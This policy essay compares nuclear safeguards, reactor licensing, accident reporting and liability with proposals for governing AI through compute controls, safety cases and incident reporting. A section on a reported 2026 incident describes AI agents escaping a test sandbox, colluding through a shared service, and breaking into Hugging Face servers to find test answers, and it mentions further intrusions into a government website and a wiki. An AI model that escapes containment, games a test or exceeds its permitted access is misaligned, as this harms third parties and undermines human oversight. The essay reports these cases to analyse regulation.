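Random sampling saves inspectors more work. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 1 kg of uranium-235, and its owner wants to divert 25 kg. If he empties 25 containers, inspectors who weigh 90 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. He could instead take 100 grams from each of 250 containers, which a rough weighing might miss, but inspectors would then need to measure only eight random containers precisely to have the same chance of catching him. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most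 sensitive material.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, and they differ from the critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. According to Baker, critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

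Inspectors also have to arrive in time. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would take one to three months starting from spent fuel, and three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit most often where the material is closest to being usable in a bomb. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

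Standard inspections focus on the nuclear sites a country has declared. By the early 1990s, Iraq had nearly built a bomb using undeclared sites. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that supplements existing safeguards. It requires participating countries to report more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, and lets inspectors visit many more sites at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, inspectors can also take swabs anywhere in the country to look for uranium particles. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had accepted the Protocol, according to the IAEA.

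Even with these powers, the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Proving that a country has no secret plant is slow. According to a 2026 EU statement, the agency has reached its broadest favourable conclusion for 75 countries and is still evaluating 63 others that accept both the basic safeguards and the Protocol.

### What inspection has achieved

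No country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty, although Baker cites a count of seven members that tried. Baker also found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the treaty's safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb usually built secret facilities, and before the Protocol, inspectors missed them in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Inspection does not fully explain why other countries never tried, since many of them probably did not want a bomb.

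Baker concludes that the strongest version of the inspection system, with the Protocol in force, has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the evidence is very limited because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon under that version. Inspectors there found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites, and Iran struggled to explain them.

North Korea shows that inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992 the first inspections revealed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After years of negotiation, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but other governments decide what to do about it. The agency's own penalties, such as suspending technical help, would hardly deter a government that wants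 a bomb.

The agency can no longer keep track of the nuclear material in Iran. Inspectors worked there almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites, and that in the latest quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has not inspected.

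Inspectors cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). If all of it is enriched to about 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. It has been unable to check for a year and a half.

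Iran told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA 2026). Whether or not that argument is sound, inspecting AI raises a related problem, because a government that declares its data centres also gives its rivals a list of targets. A government that feared the sabotage Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

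The IAEA is also an awkward precedent because it mostly inspects countries that renounced nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model for that purpose. Under three of them, each side inspected the other's declared missile sites, with quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year. At a few missile factories, teams of about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked anything leaving the factory that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors did much of the work with tools no more advanced than a tape measure.

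### Treating chips like uranium

Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from only a few plants. Training requires roughly six operations per weight for each token the model learns from, so a model with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate the training run would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, making it difficult to hide.

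An agency could give each chip a unique identifier, record who buys it, visit the data centre to confirm it is there, and check what it has been doing. The last step is the hardest, because a chip used for a forbidden model looks just like one used for weather forecasting. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training produces the weights in the snapshots.

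Sampling would help with chips too. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who examined 230 of the developer's chips at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one used in that run.

Baker considers whether governments would accept such checks. They would worry about spying, but almost every country has disclosed where its nuclear power stations are, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. Inspection would also cost little compared with the chips. Baker estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspection, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, whereas 29,000 H100s at about $30,000 each would cost nearly $900 million.

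Baker also recommends starting with a weak system and strengthening it later. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors before they covered whole countries, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This is good advice, though nuclear safeguards grew strong partly because Iraq had exposed their weakness, and a comparable failure with AI might be harder to recover from. Baker's optimism also depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and on governments caring more about AI security than they did in 2023.

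In a later and much stricter proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set limit. Some chips would have a built-in cap on operations or need a licence to keep running. Others would connect only in fixed groups, so that nobody could combine them into a larger cluster. A global register would track chips from factory to user, sellers would check their customers' identities as banks do, and governments could limit how many chips companies make. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that several of the hardware changes are not ready. Chips already in use would presumably lack them, so inspectors would still have to find those chips by other means.

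According to Hatz, Hickey (2024) concluded from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that inspection is easier when permitted and forbidden things are easy to tell apart. Later missile treaties required different types of missile to be visibly different. Chips that connect only in small groups could make inspection easier in the same way, because an inspector could recognise them without learning what their owner uses them for.

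### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, which offers some evidence about how well anyone can control chips. A year later, it tightened the rules to cover chips that designers such as Nvidia had engineered to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

American policy has been inconsistent. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. In late 2026 it began requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to stop smugglers from sending chips through them.

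Some companies do not need to smuggle chips. Until recently the rules covered where a chip went, not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet, as an investor explains in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Because chips, unlike uranium, can be used remotely, a chip register would need to list users as well as locations.

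Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes several cases. Taiwanese authorities charged a group with moving 74 servers, worth about $40 million, into China. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $510 million worth. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

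The IAEA's glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors respond with seals and identifying marks that are hard to counterfeit. In contrast, local salespeople often check Nvidia's servers, and they have an incentive to make the sale. Independent inspectors and better identifying marks could correct much of this, so chip smuggling shows that present controls are weak more than it shows that chips are impossible to control.

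The existing stock of chips is a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025 (cited in the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026)). Even the lower figure is ten times what the 10²⁶-operation run needs. The range is also wide. Before the agency lost access, inspectors knew Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, whereas a chip register would start with hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody could locate.

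Inspection would get easier with time, because chips wear out and newer ones replace them, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. But better algorithms make old chips more useful.

### A limit that keeps falling

The amount of material a bomb needs depends on physics. A bare sphere of uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kg. Designers can reduce that by surrounding the uranium with a material that reflects neutrons, or by compressing it, since a sphere at twice the density needs only a quarter of the mass. Engineers have used both methods since the 1940s, and neither can reduce the amount indefinitely. The IAEA's figures have been in use for decades, and even if their critics are right, the figures are too high by a factor of eight at most.

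By contrast, the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the effect after three years, assuming developers still use H100s.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
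| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²³ | 40 |

With a sixfold improvement each year, 17 ordinary servers with eight chips each could do the work of a site that once needed its own substation, and they would fit into a single room. The group in Taiwan allegedly smuggled 74 servers.

Nobody knows the true rate. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That equals a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. Cunningham and colleagues assume a similar gain, threefold each year. A sixfold gain is just above Ho and colleagues' range, but it is not far-fetched, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

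The table may also overstate what a small group could do. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on large scale, so a smuggler with 130 chips might benefit much less from them than a company with 29,000.

AI could make the limit fall faster by doing more of the research itself. METR found that Anthropic's models had lately been improving about twice as fast as before. If efficiency sped up as much, each year would bring two years' worth of progress, and a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, as in the last row. This is only an illustration, because METR measured test scores, not efficiency. With self-improvement of this kind, the chips an inspector can count would matter less each year, and research that could take place inside an existing data centre would matter more.

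Regulators could keep lowering the computing limit, but to keep it within a factor of two of the right number they would have to revise it every seven or eight months if efficiency tripled each year, and about every four and a half months if it rose sixfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing new models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. They point out that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

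Frequent revision keeps the limit up to date, but each cut would bring in more sites to inspect, most of them used for nothing dangerous. Very few organisations can assemble 29,000 advanced chips, whereas a great many universities and ordinary companies could afford 130. At some point governments would have to accept that they could no longer contain certain capabilities by counting chips, and rely on defences against their misuse.

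### After the model exists

Accounting works for uranium because diverting some of it leaves less behind. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found every file there could not tell whether someone had taken a copy. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive. Running the model takes a few servers rather than the thousands of chips that trained it.

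A data centre can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves. At one megabit a second, two terabytes would take about six months to copy out. This helps protect the weights from thieves and spies, but it does not stop an owner who wants to move or publish them.

Timely detection would therefore mean detection before training ends. A training run that takes 100 days on 29,000 chips would take only ten days on 290,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposed limits of 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run. A cluster running at the first limit would reach the second in about 28 hours. Monthly visits would be too slow, so large sites would need devices that record what the chips are doing between visits, similar to the IAEA's cameras, or chips that stop by themselves.

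### Which functions could an AI agency keep?

Some of the scholars Hatz reviewed expect overlapping bodies to govern AI, rather than a single body modeled on the IAEA. The IAEA's functions can be separated, and some depend on scarce materials much more than others.

An international body could set technical standards for how to count the operations in a training run, which tests should trigger a lower limit, and what records developers must keep. Without a common definition, two governments could each believe they were keeping an agreement and accuse the other of breaking it. The body could begin work before any treaty limited AI, provided it could change its standards within months.

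Inspecting large sites would also remain useful, because having more chips is still an advantage when algorithms improve. A company with 29,000 chips can use the same improvements as one with 130, and will usually train the more capable model. The newest and least understood systems are therefore likely to appear first at sites that inspectors can find. But counting chips there would not reveal whether AI had begun to redesign its successors. Inspectors would need to see training records and talk to staff, as METR did at Anthropic. Governments would have to grant foreign inspectors the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

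CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a precedent for shared research, and some people want to copy it for AI. Shared research could also give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join an international agreement, as civilian nuclear technology did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI and share its benefits. But such help can also spread the capability itself, as the reactor Canada supplied to India did. Research on inspection methods and computer security would be safer to share than the most capable models, though knowledge of software flaws can also help attackers.

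Gains in training efficiency weaken the denial of inputs more than any other function of controls. A group limited by controls to 1,000 H100s could still train the 10²⁶-operation model after about three years if efficiency tripled yearly, after less than two if it rose sixfold, and after a year and a half if it rose ninefold. That delay could greatly help people repairing software or preparing for an epidemic, but it would end as soon as someone published a model with the same abilities.

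## Reactor safety, liability and accident reporting

An inspector can count chips to learn who is able to train a large model, but not whether the model will be safe. Nuclear regulators face a similar safety question whenever a company wants to run a reactor, and each government can answer it without a treaty. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, wants AI developers to work like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

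### How a reactor gets its licence

An American company that wants to run a reactor has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant will be safe. It submits a long report on the design, the possible accidents and how the plant would respond to each, and the Commission's engineers look for gaps. If the company can't supply the evidence, it doesn't get the licence, even if nobody has shown that the reactor is dangerous. British operators make their argument in a "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) describes this as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

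The licence covers one design. The operator can make minor changes without approval, but needs approval for any change that would more than minimally raise the risk of an accident. The licence also sets conditions for shutting down the reactor. If an emergency generator breaks down, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it or start the shutdown. Inspectors from the Commission work full-time at every plant.

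Engineers also put several barriers between the fuel and the public. The fuel's ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes enclose the pellets, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a concrete containment building surrounds the vessel.

### Multiplying failure rates

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often all of a reactor's protections would fail together. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel produces enough heat to melt itself unless pumps keep cooling it, and most of the pumps need electricity. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

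Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad batch of diesel. The plant then loses all power about once in 9,300 years. A third generator would have improved the first estimate to once in ten million years, but it improves the second only to about once in 10,000, because the shared cause disables that generator too.

Such common causes have disabled safety equipment at nuclear plants. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems at once. In 2011 a tsunami left only one of the 13 emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

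The first full assessment of this kind, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated in 1975 that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen studied American designs and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. His ranking of the dangers was more useful than his overall estimate, because it showed that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered most at a time when regulators worried mainly about a large pipe bursting.

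### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics doubted that it could police an industry it was trying to expand. Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Separating the two jobs did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve that had opened to relieve pressure failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity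 escaped.

Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

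By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams included staff from other utilities, who were hard to fool. The Institute kept the plants' grades from the public but announced them to the chief executives as a group, and the industry's insurer used them in setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all.

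Even so, peer pressure needed the backing of a government regulator. The Institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

### Safety cases for AI

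*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers, like reactor operators, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a September 2026 post, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI adopted the idea as an "aspirational north star" for training its leading models. The company admitted that it could not easily make its safety cases as rigorous as a reactor's, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines call for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

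According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, OpenAI both makes the safety case and judges it, which is a worse conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission's. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions, but it is part of the same organisation.

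A good safety case also takes a long time to prepare. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot for Claude Opus 4, which took six months, drew on hundreds of people and examined nine routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 2.6-fold in six months. To keep up, developers would have to reuse most of each case and concentrate on what had changed since the last one.

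### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

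OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier signs. In May, agents had used Artifactory, a shared software store, to communicate with one another in ways nobody expected. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage, and they then escaped through a different flaw in the same service. One shared service had weakened both the agents' separation from one another and their separation from the internet, much as one flood can disable two generators. Unlike a flood, an agent can search for the weakness, which makes it a worse hazard in that respect.

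OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Like the incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the outage was a warning that did little damage and led to too little change. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out that its own agents were responsible when it asked for certain credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

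Outsiders know a good deal about the intrusion because Hugging Face published its own account, OpenAI published 37 pages, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages. But according to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. An accident investigator should be able to choose how far back to look.

OpenAI also decided whether to disclose incidents. In June, one of its models broke into an Australian government health-statistics website. OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). It had also decided not to disclose that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, until Reuters reported it (The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior,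 warns safety challenges remain* (2026)). OpenAI then started publishing reports of misbehaviour, which can include incidents that caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This is an improvement, though the company still chooses which cases to publish.

American reactor operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of serious events within hours and usually send a written report within 60 days. An industry institute shares the lessons with other plants. Australia plans to require AI companies to report incidents rapidly to a new regulator. A government review also recommended exploring protections for people who report near misses. However, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announced plan does not limit how officials may use what companies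 tell them. Such limits can encourage people to report openly. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, partly because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

A reporting law also needs to define an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States has still not settled which ones must be reported. thezvi would count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a sensible rule for a system with several barriers, because the failure of one barrier is often the only warning before all of them fail.

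### Outside evaluators and a standards body

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). These evaluators would be AI's closest equivalent to the inspectors who work at every American reactor. But the inspectors belong to an agency that can shut the plant down, while the evaluators would depend on Anthropic for access and could only advise the company or, with its agreement, publish their findings.

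Auditing has a similar weakness, because nobody can make the companies that signed the White House accord hire the auditors they promised. Illinois's law will require annual audits, but a company may release several models between them. The audits will be most useful for checking lasting arrangements, such as whether staff can stop a training run and whether anyone reads the monitors' alerts.

OpenAI would also have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate the most capable models before release. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's June proposal that the Center should recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. A staff shortage at the Center would therefore let a model through, whereas one at a nuclear regulator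 delays a reactor. The Center is also part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so Congress might eventually want to separate promotion from oversight again.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). According to 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), it would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and support testing before release. According to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), the authority is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. However, brokers have to follow FINRA's rules, and a government agency supervises FINRA.

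One AI company's failure can bring regulation on the others, as it could among the nuclear utilities. After OpenAI's model broke into an Australian website, Australia announced rules for every leading AI company. This shared risk gives the planned authority a good chance of getting its members to cooperate on incident reports. The authority is less likely to get a member to give up a profitable release, and Meta, which rejects joint standards, is not expected to be covered at first.

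### Who pays for an accident

In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk bankruptcy over a larger accident. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined sum. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each plant's owner now buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors pay up to about $160 million per reactor. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. The insurance covers suppliers as well as the owner, and after a serious accident defendants are liable even if they took reasonable care.

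The pool gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of other plants, but the $16 billion limit weakens that incentive. Fukushima has cost well over $100 billion. If a US accident cost that much, $16 billion would cover less than a sixth of it, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

Hatz reports that Trout (2024) treats nuclear liability as a precedent for AI catastrophes. About 95 reactors share the American liability pool, while a handful of companies train leading AI models. To match the pool, five companies would each have to promise $3.2 billion. The largest could probably afford this, but they would have trouble agreeing on who was liable. A reactor has one operator, whereas an AI system may have a developer, a company that built a product on it, a user, and someone who retrained a downloaded copy. Making the developer pay for all damage would simplify claims,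 but it would also discourage developers from publishing model weights.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A company would then pay for some of the risk it had imposed, even if no catastrophe had happened yet. But it would also have more reason to hide its near misses, so a legislature that adopted his proposal should punish concealment heavily.

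Courts can also block the development of a technology. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. If he won, a judge would in effect be licensing a single company's product, with far less technical help than a nuclear regulator has.

### Did regulation stall nuclear power?

Some critics think that safety rules priced nuclear power out of the market and could do the same to AI. They have good evidence. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island usually cost far more than those finished earlier. Builders had to redo completed work when the rules changed. A Long Island utility spent nearly $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never operated commercially,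 largely because state and local officials refused to take part in the evacuation planning that regulators required after the accident.

American utilities had begun to lose interest in new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates hurt projects that took a decade to build. The safety rules that followed the accident can't explain this early loss of interest, but rules were already getting stricter in those years and may have contributed to it.

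Poor management added to the cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that work was a response to regulation, so the figure doesn't separate the effects of management and regulation. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, built similar ones repeatedly and reported falling costs. The American plants that survived ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Regulation clearly raised costs, but unstable rules and one-off designs seem to have caused much of the increase.

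OpenAI's precautions have also brought significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), which says that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers. That is small compared with the cost increases at nuclear plants. A new rule also disrupts an AI model less than a nuclear plant, because a model takes months to make and the developer can often apply the rule to the next one. Delay may hurt AI companies more than expense, since a rival could overtake them while they write a safety case. This is a reason to apply the same rules to all of them at once.

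### Rules for a design that keeps changing

Reactor engineers know most of the ways a plant can fail because they have watched similar pumps and valves for decades. They can estimate a failure rate for a generator because next year's generator will be much like this year's. An AI developer has no such record for a model that is a few months old, so multiplying made-up failure rates for its safeguards would give a precise number that meant very little. The kind of diagram reactor engineers use to show which parts depend on which would still be useful, and might have drawn attention to Artifactory.

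| Nuclear rule | Does it need a fixed design? | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a design | Yes | Approval up to a set capability, then a new review |
| Numerical risk assessment | Yes | A search for shared weaknesses, without trusting the total |
| Several barriers | Partly | Barriers retested against each stronger model |
| Conditions for stopping | Partly | A pause whenever monitoring fails or an alert stays unexplained |
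| Resident inspectors | No | Permanent evaluators who report to a regulator |
| Event reports | No | Prompt reports that include near misses |
| Pooled liability | No | A pool of developers, with clear rules on who pays |

OpenAI has proposed a version of what the first row describes. It wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To set the limits, it favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without passing a limit. OpenAI also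 does not specify who would enforce the limits.

Conditions for stopping are easier to write. OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity if an alert signals a likely serious security violation and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This resembles the 72-hour rule for a broken generator, and it applies whoever designed the model. But it works only if monitors can still recognise misbehaviour as the models change.

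That may become harder if AI helps to write its own successors. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the same model designed the new system, built its sandbox and monitored it, one blind spot could defeat all three protections. Reactor designers address this problem by using different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as one pump driven by electricity and another by steam. An AI regulator could likewise require that a separately developed model check the work, and that people who understand the safeguards approve any change to them. Models trained on similar text may still share blind spots, so the regulator would have to test whether they fail independently.
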